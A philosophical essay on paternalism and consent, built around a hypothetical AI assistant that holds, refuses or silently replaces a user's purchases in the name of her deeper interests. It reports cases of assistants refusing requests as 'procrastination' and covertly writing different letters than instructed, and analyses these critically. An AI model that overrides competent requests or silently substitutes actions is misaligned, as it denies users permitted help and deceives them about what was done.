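A person can do exactly what someone wants and still disrespect their wishes. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, imagines Bob, who needs a feeding tube after a stroke but understands the risks and refuses the surgery. A doctor who operates anyway is plainly being paternalistic. Suppose instead that she weighs Bob's refusal along with everything else, decides he is better off without an operation he so dislikes, and tells him she has decided against it. Bob gets what he wants because he wants it, but he can still object that the decision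 was not hers to make.

In Groll's terms, this doctor treats Bob's will as "substantially decisive", meaning that it carries the most weight when she works out what is good for him. She should have treated it as "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the matter, so she does not need to work out what is good for him. Carl, another patient in Groll's paper, is too confused to understand the surgery, so weighing his will would have been right. Groll proposes that A acts paternalistically towards B when A acts for B's good without treating B's will as structurally decisive.

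On Groll's criterion, an assistant that acts on a user's deeper interests can be paternalistic even when it does what the user asks. Suppose Dana asks for a train ticket. The assistant checks the request against its estimate of what she would want on reflection, finds no conflict, and buys the ticket. By this criterion it has acted paternalistically, because it used her request as evidence about her good, as the doctor did. An assistant designed to check every instruction this way would act paternalistically each time, even if it never overrode her. Claude comes closer to treating the user's will as structurally decisive when it follows Anthropic's instruction to voice its concerns about a bug fix and then try to do it the user's way.

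Dana's setting can affect whether the assistant's choice is paternalistic. She has no wish about dental plans, but she has said who she wants to choose one, and an assistant that picks a plan *because* she asked it to is treating that wish as decisive. Without the setting, the same choice would resemble Groll's example of Sabina, who secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Sabina isn't going against Ernest's will, since it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, but she is still being paternalistic. Groll adds a version in which Ernest happens to want his debts paid, but Sabina's attitude is no better because she doesn't care whether he does. Likewise, Dana's consent makes a difference only if the assistant acts on it. One way to check is to switch the setting off and see whether the assistant stops choosing for her.

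In the override cases, Dana has expressed her will twice, through the setting and through the request. The assistant can't treat both as decisive when they conflict, and Groll's criterion doesn't determine which should prevail.

Groll does not think all paternalism is wrong. Eleanor, who owns a company, bans trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good after they unanimously oppose the ban. Zella, who also owns a company, introduces the same ban because her employees petition for it and she agrees it would be good for them. Both women act on their own view of the employees' good, so Groll's criterion counts both acts as paternalistic. But only Eleanor acts because she distrusts her employees' judgment, and in 2012 Groll thought this made her act wrong. On that account, a request can remove the insult of distrust even if the act remains paternalistic.

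The dental plan is at least as innocent as Zella's ban. The held purchase looks more like Eleanor's case, except that Dana may have asked for the assistant's distrust by telling it that she can't trust herself in online shops. Groll's later view handles this better, because by 2018 he had largely stopped explaining the wrong by the paternalist's disrespectful motive and looked instead at whether the other person had authorised the act.

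### Definitions without a consent condition

Sunstein's 2014 definition, which is based on distrust of people's choices, gives the defender the least help. Dana chose to let the assistant pick a dental plan, and it accepted her choice. But when it holds her purchase, refuses her order or replaces her booking, it acts on doubt about a choice she has just made. Under this definition, those acts are paternalistic whether or not she switched on the setting.

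An assistant that doesn't put the purchase through is acting paternalistically because it distrusts her later choice, even though, as a defender might point out, it trusts her earlier choice of the setting. If it put the purchase through simply because she asked, it would not be distrusting either choice.

Dworkin objects that the definition Sunstein and Richard Thaler used when they introduced nudges is too broad. It counts any attempt to influence people's choices for their own good as paternalism, which he says could just as well be called "benevolence". Sunstein's 2014 definition avoids some of this difficulty by requiring distrust, a condition that fits the overrides well.

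| Definition | Dental plan | Held purchase | Refused order | Silent booking | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | No | If her request cancels the setting | If it does, and she can't easily order elsewhere | If her request cancels the setting | Paternalism requires interference without consent |
| Husak | No | Yes, unless she can easily release it | Yes, if she can't easily order elsewhere | Yes | Earlier consent doesn't stop an interference from being paternalistic when she now wants something else |
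| Shiffrin | No | If her request takes the decision back | If her request takes the decision back | If her request takes the decision back | Nobody substitutes judgment on a matter that she has handed over |
| Groll | No, if the assistant acts because she delegated | If the request is the will that counts | If the request is the will that counts | If the request is the will that counts | Her will must settle the matter |
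| Sunstein | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The assistant distrusts her choice, and consent is not part of the definition |

The dental plan is not paternalistic under any of the five definitions. But the fact that Dana once switched on a setting is not enough, under any of them, to make the overrides non-paternalistic. Under Dworkin's, Shiffrin's and Groll's definitions, someone defending the overrides must also show that the setting still counts after she has asked for something else.

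If consent doesn't stop an act from being paternalistic, some overrides are worse than others. Cholbi distinguishes three powers people use to choose: recognising which options are worth considering, deciding among them, and carrying out the decision. His example is a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult child to drink. She might try to keep the child from learning of alcohol's appeal, exaggerate its dangers, or hide a phone call from a friend who drinks. Hiding the call is the least serious if the child already intends to stay sober, because it doesn't change that aim.

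If Dana is trying to spend less, holding an impulsive purchase is like hiding the call. An assistant that removed tempting products from her search results would interfere more deeply, and she would be less likely to notice.

### Approval after the act

Dana gave prior consent when she switched on the setting. A defender might also appeal to subsequent consent, for example, if Dana is annoyed when the assistant holds her purchase but is content with the delay by the next morning.

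Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, gave consent after the act the same kind of role as consent before it. On Carter's definition, a paternalistic act is one that coercively interferes with someone, or tries to, mainly to protect or promote that person's welfare. Consent doesn't stop such an act from being paternalistic, but it can justify it, because the person gives up the right not to suffer interference. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, a critical reply, sets out the consent that Carter required. The person must either

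- explicitly consent before the interference; or
- explicitly consent afterwards, or be disposed to consent when asked or on learning some relevant fact.

The disposition clause already covers more than actual agreement, because a person can be disposed to agree without ever having agreed to anything. An assistant could too easily conclude that Dana would agree to nearly anything if she learned the right fact.

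Husak rejects Dworkin's early suggestion that a parent who restricts a child is betting on the child's later recognition that the restriction was wise. Suppose a father must decide at dinner whether to withhold ice cream from his son Billy. It doesn't help him to hear that the answer depends on Billy's opinion in twenty years. Billy might also change his mind several times, and it isn't clear which opinion should count. If a bus kills Billy before he has formed one, his father surely didn't act wrongly by withholding the ice cream. People also come to welcome many things they never consented to. A man whose wife leaves him may later marry someone he loves more and be glad she left. He still didn't consent to her leaving, and it would be absurd to divide their property as if he had.

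Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, agrees that being glad of something is different from consenting to it. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside, you can be glad and still demand the price of the bag. You can also consent without being glad, as Chwang did when he gave permission to a graduate student who had already cited one of his unpublished drafts. He hadn't wanted the citation, but he didn't mind it. Not minding in this sense involves giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation, and Chwang holds that it is what matters morally in every kind of consent. On his view, a person can have that attitude after an act as easily as before it.

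Chwang answers other objections to later consent by showing that they apply equally to prior consent. The person might die before approving, but a surgeon might likewise operate relying on a forged consent form. Both the surgeon and the person who expected later approval can have done nothing wrong if we judge them by what they reasonably believed, and both can be in the wrong if we judge by the facts. Consent produced by brainwashing is worthless whether it comes before the act or after it. Chwang also accepts that in some matters, sex above all, a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given earlier or later.

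These replies show that later approval can matter, but they don't quite show that it makes the earlier act permissible. Chwang suggests that subsequent consent might be a kind of forgiveness. But people normally forgive wrongs, so if Dana forgives the assistant for holding her purchase, that seems to imply that holding it was wrong. Her forgiveness may end her complaint without showing that the assistant was entitled to hold the purchase.

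Chwang's account also rules out treating Dana's failure to complain about the silent booking as consent. Chwang distinguishes having no attitude to something from not minding it, and Dana has no attitude to the change if she never finds out that the assistant made it.

Later reactions do help in deciding what to do next time. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if the man on Mill's unsafe bridge condemns the people who stopped him, the original interference remains justified, provided that nobody knew he would object, but interfering with him again would be wrong. By the same reasoning, if the assistant had good grounds for holding Dana's purchase, her anger doesn't prove that the first hold was wrong, but it does make a second one much harder to defend.

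### Agreement that nobody gave

Hypothetical consent is the most tempting kind for an assistant to rely on. Contractualists, who test moral rules by asking what people would agree to under suitable conditions, sometimes use it to justify paternalism. For instance, since we know we are prone to depression, we might all agree to let others briefly restrain us from suicide while they find out whether we are ill. Husak does not object to describing reasonable interference in these terms, but insists that hypothetical consent is not actual consent.

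A further problem is that an assistant like Dana's would in effect be giving itself permission. It estimates that a better-informed and more reflective Dana would want her order refused, infers that this Dana would agree to the refusal, and concludes that it has her consent. But the inferred agreement adds no support to the judgment it is supposed to authorise, because both come from the same estimate. If the estimate is wrong, so is the agreement.

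Asking Dana is different from inferring her agreement, as some invented figures show. Suppose the assistant's estimates of what she would want on reflection are right 80% of the time. If it infers her agreement from an estimate, the chance that it is right is still 80%. Now suppose it asks her, and she accepts 95% of the proposals that fit what she would want on reflection and 30% of those that don't. Her "yes" raises the chance that the proposal is right to 93% (0.76 ÷ 0.82), and her "no" lowers it to 22% (0.04 ÷ 0.18). Her answer is also more than evidence, because she is entitled to refuse even a proposal that would be good for her.

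The defender may fairly reply that Dana actually agreed to let the assistant use its estimate. But this reply relies on her prior consent to the setting and no longer on hypothetical agreement.

A different defence is that Dana's deeper interests are still Dana's own, so acting on them imposes nothing foreign. Ben-Moshe considers a case of this kind in *Internal and External Paternalism*. Mr. R., paralysed a few days earlier in a riding accident, asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He is mentally competent, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the doctors should refuse because Mr. R. is not himself.

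Ben-Moshe calls this "internal" paternalism because the intern appeals to the values of Mr. R.'s "true" or "ideal" self. He thinks this is easier to justify than imposing society's values, especially if Mr. R. could come to recognise the authority of his ideal self's values by thinking it through. But it remains paternalism until Mr. R. does recognise their authority, at which point he consents and nobody needs to overrule him. If he still wants to die after discussing it at length, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really wants.

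A user's deeper interests are close to what Ben-Moshe means by the values of an ideal self, so overriding Dana to serve those interests is internal paternalism at best. The case for overriding her is also weaker in one respect than the case for overriding Mr. R. A mistake about a ventilator is fatal, which gives doctors a reason to wait while a patient thinks. If Dana could come to see that her order is a mistake, the assistant can usually just tell her why.

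### Authority without consent

One defense of the assistant does not rely on consent. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that legitimate authorities serve the people they direct, which is known as the service conception of authority. On this view, a directive is binding on you if you would conform better to the reasons you already have by following it than by trying to work out for yourself what those reasons require.

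A diver coming up from deep water has good reason to avoid decompression sickness, and she is more likely to avoid it if she makes the stops her instructor orders than if she relies on how she feels. She should therefore follow the instructor's schedule rather than weigh it against her own judgment, whether or not she has promised to obey.

Raz added a proviso that, on the matter in question, conforming to reason must be more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with a superb record has no authority over whom you marry, because choosing a spouse yourself matters more than getting a somewhat better match. The proviso also sorts Dana's decisions sensibly, since she loses little by not choosing her own dental plan but would lose a great deal if the assistant chose her friends or ended her engagement.

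On this view, Dana's consent is secondary. Husak quotes Raz's view that consent creates an obligation only when considerations independent of the consent give it that power. To have authority, the assistant would need to be better than Dana at following the reasons that apply to her, on each kind of matter it decides. In the insurance example, its expected error cost was only $10 lower than hers, which is a weak basis for authority.

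The philosopher Stephen Darwall's main objection, as Groll summarises it, is that Raz's account implies that people have authority when they don't. Dana's neighbour may know far more about nutrition than she does, and she might eat better if she did everything he told her. She may be foolish to ignore him, but he has no right to dictate what she eats, and she does him no wrong by eating something else. On Raz's account, an assistant she had never switched on could likewise acquire authority over her insurance just by being good at it. Raz thinks authority can be explained by the reasons people already have, whereas Darwall thinks one party can give another binding orders only if some authority already exists between them.

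Even if Raz is right, his test covers only when Dana ought to follow a directive, whereas in the overrides the assistant itself acts on her account. Perhaps she ought to obey an instruction not to buy something, but the defender must still show that the assistant may hold her money until tomorrow. The natural basis for that further argument is the permission she gave when she switched on the setting.

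## When an earlier permission meets a later refusal

Months ago, Dana gave her assistant permission to act on her deeper interests. Now, at one in the morning, she tells it to buy a $400 coat. The assistant holds the order because it estimates that she would not want the coat on reflection. She replies, "Buy it now." A defender of the hold has to show that her earlier permission still counts after this refusal.

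Conflicts like this already happen. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports about AI systems, including some in which the system resisted a request because of what it had inferred from the user's past. In one report, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, noted that there had been several "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused to help.

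Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people in which an assistant resisted the same instruction, to cancel an arrangement, in different ways. When it resisted openly, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent still matched the instruction. When it quietly wrote a letter suspending the arrangement instead, people sent letters about as often as usual, and 75% sent the suspension letter. Eleven of them reported that they ultimately wanted to cancel. Dana's silent booking carries the same danger.

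Yang treats an override as a fault only when the user has not authorised it, and excludes cases in which the user asked the assistant to follow a standing rule. Dana's defender will say her setting is such a rule.

### Why a refusal normally wins

A refusal normally overrides permission the same person gave earlier. If Dana tells a neighbour on Monday that he may borrow her car on Friday, but changes her mind on Friday morning, he may not take the car, even if her reason is silly and he knows she will be sorry by Saturday.

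A later refusal doesn't always override an earlier permission. The person refusing must be in a fit state to do so, so a surgeon operating without anaesthetic might carry on when a patient in agony begs her to stop. Some contracts also hold people to what they agreed, which is why a landlord can't evict a tenant overnight. Other things matter besides consent, so the neighbour could still take the car to get an injured child to hospital.

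The rule is harder to explain than it looks. Autonomy doesn't explain it, because if the neighbour held Dana to Monday's decision, she would still be living by her own decision. Treating Monday's Dana and Friday's Dana as separate people doesn't explain it either, because her promises on Monday would then not bind her on Friday, and they do.

A more promising explanation, similar to a familiar account of why promises bind, depends on which general rule would serve people best. Irrevocable consent would let people protect their plans against a loss of nerve, while the actual rule, under which consent is revocable, lets them back out when they learn something new or start to care about different things. People can get some of the benefits of either rule under the other. If consent were irrevocable, Dana could lend the car on condition that she still wants to on Friday. Under the actual rule,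 she can promise not to back out, or agree to pay a penalty if she does.

These devices sometimes fail, and some failures are worse than others. Someone who fails to bind herself usually misses out on something good, but giving irrevocable consent by mistake leaves another person with access to her home, body or money after she wants it to end. It is also easier to find out what a person wants now than what she meant last month, because she can state her present wishes with an authority that nobody has over an old and possibly ambiguous remark.

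An assistant has a dated record of Dana's choice, so it does not have to rely on memory. But her words, "act on what I would really want," don't settle whether she meant the permission to still apply after she gives a direct order against it. The assistant can ask her which she meant. Dana could also give irrevocable consent by mistake, which is a serious danger here because the assistant can use her accounts.

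Defenders might reply that the law often holds people to agreements they regret. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) argues against giving a person's later self priority when she wants to escape a contract. However, irrevocable consent makes most sense when someone else has relied on it and the person who gave it loses little by keeping to it. A tenant relies on a lease by moving in and arranging a life around it, but Dana's assistant has made no such arrangements around its permission to overrule her.

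A promise would not solve the problem either. Husak describes Eric, who drives to a party and gives his keys to his friend Jill, begging her not to return them if he gets drunk. When he later demands them, he can point out that Jill made her promise to him, so he can release her from it. Dana can likewise release the assistant from any promise it made to her. If she wants to be held to an earlier decision, she needs an arrangement designed to hold even if she later objects.

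### Ulysses and his crew

A Ulysses contract is an instruction to enforce a person's present decision against their later objection. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, as *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* recounts. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose songs lure sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, put beeswax in their ears and ignore his pleas until the ship has passed the Sirens' shores. Bell, in *Thwarting the diseased will*, points out that such an arrangement is unusual because it is meant to thwart the wishes a person expects to have, whereas other advance directives are meant to carry them out.

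In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They have plenty of evidence. The goddess Circe described the danger before anyone heard the song, and Ulysses gave his order before the song could affect him. He told the crew exactly what to do, and the order expired at a place they could see from the ship.

Husak doubts that Ulysses's order adds much to the crew's justification for ignoring his later pleas. If Ulysses had never given the order and had begged the crew to steer towards the Sirens, they would have been just as right to ignore him, because the song had driven him mad.

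The philosopher Andy Egan imagined subtler Sirens, whose song leaves listeners calm and rational but changes what they want. This Ulysses no longer cares about getting home, and he explains clearly why the crew should untie him. Some philosophers think the crew are by now kidnapping him, while others think his earlier order still holds. Dana, who is sane and wants a coat at one in the morning, is closer to this second Ulysses.

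### Directives for a psychiatric crisis

Some people with severe mental illness make a version of this contract with their clinicians. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well asks to be admitted to hospital and treated during a future episode, even if she refuses at the time. These directives suit bipolar disorder because severe episodes tend to recur, and people often lose the capacity to decide about treatment during an episode and regain it afterwards.

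The best evidence of what patients think comes from a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports that 77% of the 932 respondents with the diagnosis thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it. It also analyses the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Among the 65 opponents, 40% said their thinking in a crisis was still valid, and about half had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date.

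The 77% figure is probably too high for people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.6% of the people on the list completed a questionnaire, and they read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea. The reasons are more informative, and most supporters wanted their earlier wishes to prevail because they expected to lose the ability to decide. Many spoke from experience, since 62% of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health.

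*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles on the ethics of these directives. Thirty-eight cited promoting autonomy as a reason for them, and 26 raised the worry that they diminish it. The review suggests that this is partly because people mean different things by autonomy. A directive can help someone follow her long-term plans while stopping her from doing what she wants today.

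The review also distinguishes "capacity-sensitive" directives, which override a refusal only when the person has lost the capacity to decide, from "capacity-insensitive" ones, which override competent refusals too. The objection that directives put past wishes above present ones applies mainly to capacity-insensitive directives. Dana's setting is open to this objection. It would have to be capacity-insensitive to justify holding the coat, because adults who shop late at night are nearly always competent to do so.

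Dutch law has explicit rules for self-binding directives, which Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) describe in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. A person writes the directive with the professional treating her, and an independent physician must assess her capacity. The directive must state which circumstances call for involuntary treatment, what the treatment is, how long it may last and when it must stop. Getting legal authorisation to act on it can take more than four weeks, which is too slow for a crisis.

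A directive can also bind more firmly in one direction than the other. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Dutch psychiatric directives serve mainly to give clinicians advance consent, and clinicians can override the preferences in them during involuntary treatment. Similarly, if a company that earned money from sales designed Dana's setting, it might let the assistant overrule her when she declined to buy something but not when she bought too much.

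*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) contains the first published case report of such a directive in use. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, wrote hers in south-east London. In it she described in her own words how clinicians could tell that she had lost capacity. When manic, for instance, she spends a lot of money, hardly sleeps and invites random people into her life. Her clinicians postponed the drafting when they noticed that depression was affecting her answers, and resumed once she had recovered.

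When she later became manic, she disowned the document and said she had written it while depressed. This was partly true and could have stopped the clinicians from using the document. But the document recorded that her thinking had cleared before she finished it, and a consultant psychiatrist had assessed her capacity at the time. She went into hospital against her will. Almost a year later, she told an interviewer that the clinicians should have followed the document and that she wanted to keep it.

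The researchers chose Jessica's case because it showed self-binding clearly and she was keen to publish it, so we can't infer from it how often people look back with approval. The case also shows how easily a directive can go unused. Jessica dealt with at least 13 professionals during the crisis, but only two used the document in planning her treatment, and both had worked in a team involved in the project.

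### Casinos that turn people away

Gambling self-exclusion has a business enforce a customer's earlier decision not to gamble there. Most American states that allow gambling have some form of it. In the New Jersey scheme Husak described, people had to enrol in person, could exclude themselves for one year, five years or life, and could not cancel. Casino staff had to turn them away, and anyone who got in and won had to forfeit the winnings.

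Husak imagines Smith, who signed up for a lifetime gambling ban and returns several years later to say that he has overcome his problem and would like to place a modest bet. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that if Smith's decision to give up his right to change his mind was fully voluntary, it must still govern. Husak thinks this goes too far. Smith may have been less clear-headed when he enrolled than he is now. He may never have had a gambling problem at all, and may have signed only because his wife threatened to leave him. The casino manager has no way of knowing whether any of this is true.

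To isolate the effect of consent, Husak adds Jones, who is just like Smith except that he never enrolled. Husak tentatively thinks the manager should treat the two men alike if he somehow knows as much about Jones as about Smith. Smith's enrolment may give the manager standing to interfere. Otherwise, it matters mostly as evidence that gambling harms Smith, though it may also shift the burden of proof.

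On this view, an assistant should consider what it can learn about Dana from her permission. If she wrote that she shops when she can't sleep and regrets most of what she buys, the assistant has good reason to think she may regret buying the coat. It learns almost nothing if she only tapped a setting that offers to act on what she would really want, because nearly everyone would like that kind of help.

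There is little evidence here on how well self-exclusion works. Husak cites a 2000 study by Robert Ladouceur and colleagues in which 30% of participants stopped gambling completely after enrolling. The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of them would have stopped anyway, or how many of the rest cut down. Husak also notes that people who can't enter a casino may go to a racetrack or buy lottery tickets, where the odds are worse. Casinos have little financial reason to enforce the scheme strictly, since compulsive gamblers provide 27% to 50% of their revenue, by one estimate he cites.

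Software for limiting screen time raises a similar problem of strictness on a smaller scale. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) explain in *SwitchTube* that people easily ignore weak limits, such as a warning they can dismiss with a tap, and often abandon tools that block a website completely. They built three versions of a YouTube app, one that opened on recommendations, one that opened on a search box and one that let people switch between the two. Forty-six people who wanted to change their viewing used each version for a week. The switchable version generally gave them a greater sense of agency and more satisfaction, and helped them keep to their goals. A way out therefore doesn't have to undermine a commitment, at least over a week and for people who already want to change.

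An earlier rule can also leave the user too easy a way out. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote standing rules for AI agents but mostly postponed the decisions by having the agent ask them each time. When it asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests.

### What gives the earlier decision its authority

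In his dissertation, *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), Ryan Spellecy argued that the contract in Homer protected Ulysses' autonomy and his plans for the future, but that modern contracts differ from it and need further justification. In *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003), Spellecy looks for that justification in theories of planning. People often have to settle a matter in advance and then stick to it, because a plan is useless if they reopen it at every temptation. If a contract is part of such a plan, enforcing it helps the person do what she set out to do. Spellecy concludes that enforcing some of these contracts may be justified as weak paternalism, even against a patient who is legally competent.

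Van Willigenburg and Delaere offer a different defence in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005), arguing that the contracts protect a person's authenticity rather than her control over herself. Standing and Lawlor argue in *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* that competence comes in degrees. A patient who is competent enough to refuse treatment may still be less competent than she was when she signed, which gives some reason to prefer her earlier decision. Similarly, Dana might be competent at one in the morning but a worse judge of coats than she was on Sunday afternoon.

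All these views need some way to tell a lapse from a real change of plan. In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) argues that a person has authority to bind herself only to the extent that her earlier decision expresses the values she still has at the later time better than her later decision does. If Dana is saving for a flat and still cares about it at one in the morning, a rule against late-night shopping may express her values better than her order for the coat. If she has decided that she would rather dress well and go on renting, the rule expresses values she no longer has, so it loses its authority over her.

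Franklin-Hall's condition also helps with the subtler Sirens. The crew can keep Ulysses tied if the song has only suppressed his love for his family for an hour, since that love may still be his, but they should let him go if he has truly stopped caring about his family. They may not be able to tell which has happened, because he might say the same things in either case.

A more basic difficulty is that Franklin-Hall's condition compares two decisions, but Dana decided nothing about coats, money or shopping at night when she switched on "act on what I would really want". The assistant would have to fill in the earlier decision with its own estimate of what she wants. To override her order, it would then have to find that this estimate expresses her values better, which means comparing her order with its own opinion.

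### Changing one's mind

Making a decision and later changing one's mind are both exercises of autonomy, but supporters of Ulysses contracts often describe the earlier decision as the person's own and the later one as something that happens to her. One of the survey respondents who rejected self-binding directives wrote that even when "mad" people "have the right to make decisions even if they are bad ones".

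An earlier decision can also be less informed than a later one. Husak points out that young adults often say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but many of those who become disabled want very much to go on living. They had been predicting how they would feel about something they could barely imagine, and they know more once it has happened. Dana is in a similar position when she makes a general rule about purchases she hasn't yet seen.

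This objection is strongest when the later choice reflects something the person has learned, and weakest when she predicted the change herself and explained why nobody should trust it. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) similarly distinguishes between people who know they will face a temptation and people who are unsure about the future. The first group has reason to commit in advance, as when someone leaves her credit cards at home before going to a casino, while the second has reason to stay flexible. Dana may need to commit in advance on late-night shopping and stay flexible about nearly everything else, but a general setting treats all her decisions alike.

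### Testing two versions of Dana's instruction

The most credible Ulysses contracts have a named trigger, a foreseen impairment, a specified response and an end date. Each limits how much the other party has to judge for itself. The trigger determines when it should act, and the foreseen impairment is the reason to give the later refusal less weight than usual. The specified response keeps it from adding measures of its own, and the end date limits how long a mistake can last.

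| | Trigger | Foreseen impairment | Response | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | The ship nears the Sirens | Their song drives sailors mad | Keep him tied | The ship has passed |
| Dutch directive | Circumstances the person describes | Loss of capacity in a crisis | Treatment the person specifies | A maximum duration and stopping conditions |
| New Jersey self-exclusion | The person enters a casino | A gambling problem, which nobody verifies | Turn the person away and confiscate any winnings | One year, five years or never |
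| Dana's general setting | None | None | Whatever the assistant thinks best | None, until she withdraws it |

The lifetime ban is weak on two of the four conditions, which helps explain why Smith's case is so hard. Dana's general setting fails all of them. It is also close to blanket consent, which raises problems even when nobody later objects.

Suppose Dana writes an instruction of her own one Sunday afternoon. She has been sleeping badly, and she sent back 14 of the last 20 things she bought late at night. "For the next three months," she writes, "if I order clothes costing more than $100 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., hold the order until noon, even if I tell you not to. Then ask me once and do what I say."

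This version passes because she has named the trigger, explained from experience why her later orders deserve less trust, limited the response to a delay and set an end date. When she demands the coat at one in the morning, the assistant can delay the purchase without deciding whether she needs a coat. The instruction probably also meets Franklin-Hall's condition, provided that she still cares about what she was trying to save. Even Husak's view offers some support for the delay, because her record of returns would be good evidence without her consent.

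A critic who thinks a competent refusal should always override an earlier permission will still object, and in some cases the critic would be right. If Dana says the coat is for a funeral at ten that morning, she is no longer in the situation she wrote the rule for, and the assistant should buy it. She could allow for such cases by adding a way to override the rule that takes some effort, such as typing a sentence about why she can't wait. She should also be able to cancel the whole rule, effective at noon the next day. She would then be bound for one night at most, and she could still buy the coat from the shop's own website.

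The other version relies on the general setting. At three in the afternoon, Dana asks the assistant to book a pottery course for $900. It refuses because she has given up two hobbies in the past year and it estimates she will give up this one too. She replies that she knows about the hobbies and wants the course anyway.

This refusal fails every condition. Dana never mentioned courses or said that her judgment about them was poor. She did not ask the assistant to refuse anything, and it has set no end date for the refusal. Her past is relevant, and the assistant was right to bring it up, but she has now considered it and decided. Perhaps she will give up pottery by March. Or perhaps she gave up the other hobbies because she wanted to do pottery all along, which her record could hardly show. The assistant has done what Yang describes and let its understanding of her past overrule what she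 asks for now.

The assistant would fail even more badly if it silently booked a cheaper course, because Dana would not know that anything was holding her back. Ulysses could feel the ropes, and Jessica had a copy of her directive.

### Who decides that Dana is not herself

A defender might reply that Dana doesn't need to name a trigger, because the assistant can tell when she is not herself by comparing her behavior with how she usually writes, when she sleeps and how fast she spends. If her messages are suddenly full of mistakes and she orders six coats in ten minutes, the assistant has some reason to think something is wrong.

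Such signs are useful, but they produce many false alarms when impairment is rare. In an invented example, Dana is impaired for 2% of her orders, and the assistant detects 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 orders, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 49, so only 27% of its flags are right. Now suppose that it checks only the late-night orders covered by her own rule, with the same error rates, and that she is impaired for 40% of them. In 100 such orders, it correctly flags 36 and wrongly flags 3, so 92% of its flags are right.

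The figures also depend on somebody being able to tell when she was impaired. If the assistant treats disagreement with its estimate as a sign that she is not herself, every refusal will look like a reason to overrule her. The assistant that diagnosed procrastination came close to this when it treated the user's repeated requests as grounds for refusing the next one.

People who enforce other Ulysses contracts face some checks. Jill and the other guests can see that Eric is drunk. In England and Wales, two doctors and a specialist social worker have to agree before a hospital can admit someone like Jessica against her will, and they can take her directive into account. Dana's assistant, however, estimates what she would want, judges whether she is fit to disagree and enforces its own conclusion. Nobody else reviews the case unless she complains, and by then the assistant has already classed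 her complaint as a symptom.

Dana could reduce the problem by describing her warning signs while she is well, as Jessica did. She could also name a friend whom the assistant must consult before it refuses anything she can't easily get elsewhere. Consulting a friend about the coat would be excessive, and the friend would probably be asleep. A hold that ends at noon needs less checking in advance, because Dana can review it the next day. If the assistant shows her what it held and why, she can tell it whether she is grateful, and drop the rule if she isn't.

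Sometimes nobody will be available to check, and Dana will have made no rule that applies. The assistant can then follow Husak's advice about a friend who asks you in the morning not to let him skip the gym. If he later decides to stay home, you may remind him forcefully of what he said, but if he still refuses to go, you have to respect his decision. The assistant can remind Dana about her savings and the 14 returns, and ask whether she is sure. If she says yes, it should buy the coat.

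## How specific and how informed a permission must be

Dana's general setting fails as a Ulysses contract, but a defender might say that she meant it only as an ordinary permission, which doesn't need triggers or an end date. The critic answers that even an ordinary permission has to be about something. When Dana switched on "act on what I would really want", she had no coat, pottery course or dental plan in mind. She can't have agreed to the refusal of a course she had never heard of, so nothing she did months earlier licenses that refusal.

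As it stands, this objection would also rule out ordinary permissions. If a man gives a friend $20 and says "get me something for lunch", he hasn't agreed to a cheese sandwich in particular, yet the friend may buy one. Nearly every useful permission covers acts that the person giving it can't yet identify. The critic therefore has to explain what is wrong with Dana's setting that isn't wrong with the lunch errand. It may be that she knew too little about what she was permitting, that the permission had no limits, or that some of what it covers isn't hers to delegate.

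A permission can have any one of these defects without the others. A retired lawyer who signs all her affairs over to her son may know what she is doing but set no limits. A tenant who signs a one-page form in a language he can't read has agreed to something narrow that he doesn't understand. A man who sells himself into slavery after taking legal advice may be well informed and agree to clear terms. Adding limits would help the lawyer and a translation would help the tenant, but neither remedy would make the slave's contract binding.

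### What a person has to know

Doctors and medical ethicists have long argued about the need for information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry, informed consent replaced an older trust in physicians' decisions, often based on the assumption that "doctor knows best". Dana's setting looks like a return to that older trust, with an assistant in the doctor's place.

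*How to rethink informed consent* (Manson and O'Neill, 2012) contrasts two models of how people communicate and argues that consent works by waiving norms that otherwise apply. Cutting someone open is normally an assault, and passing on someone's medical record is normally a breach of confidence. A patient who consents to an operation waives the norm against cutting her open, but only for one surgeon and one procedure. Other norms stay in force, so the surgeon still may not be careless or lie to her. This account differs from a common picture of informed consent, in which the doctor discloses the facts, the patient takes them in and then decides, and more facts always make for better consent.

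Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can't be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. A patient doesn't need a complete list of facts, but her doctor has to communicate intelligibly, accurately and honestly enough for her to know what she is setting aside.

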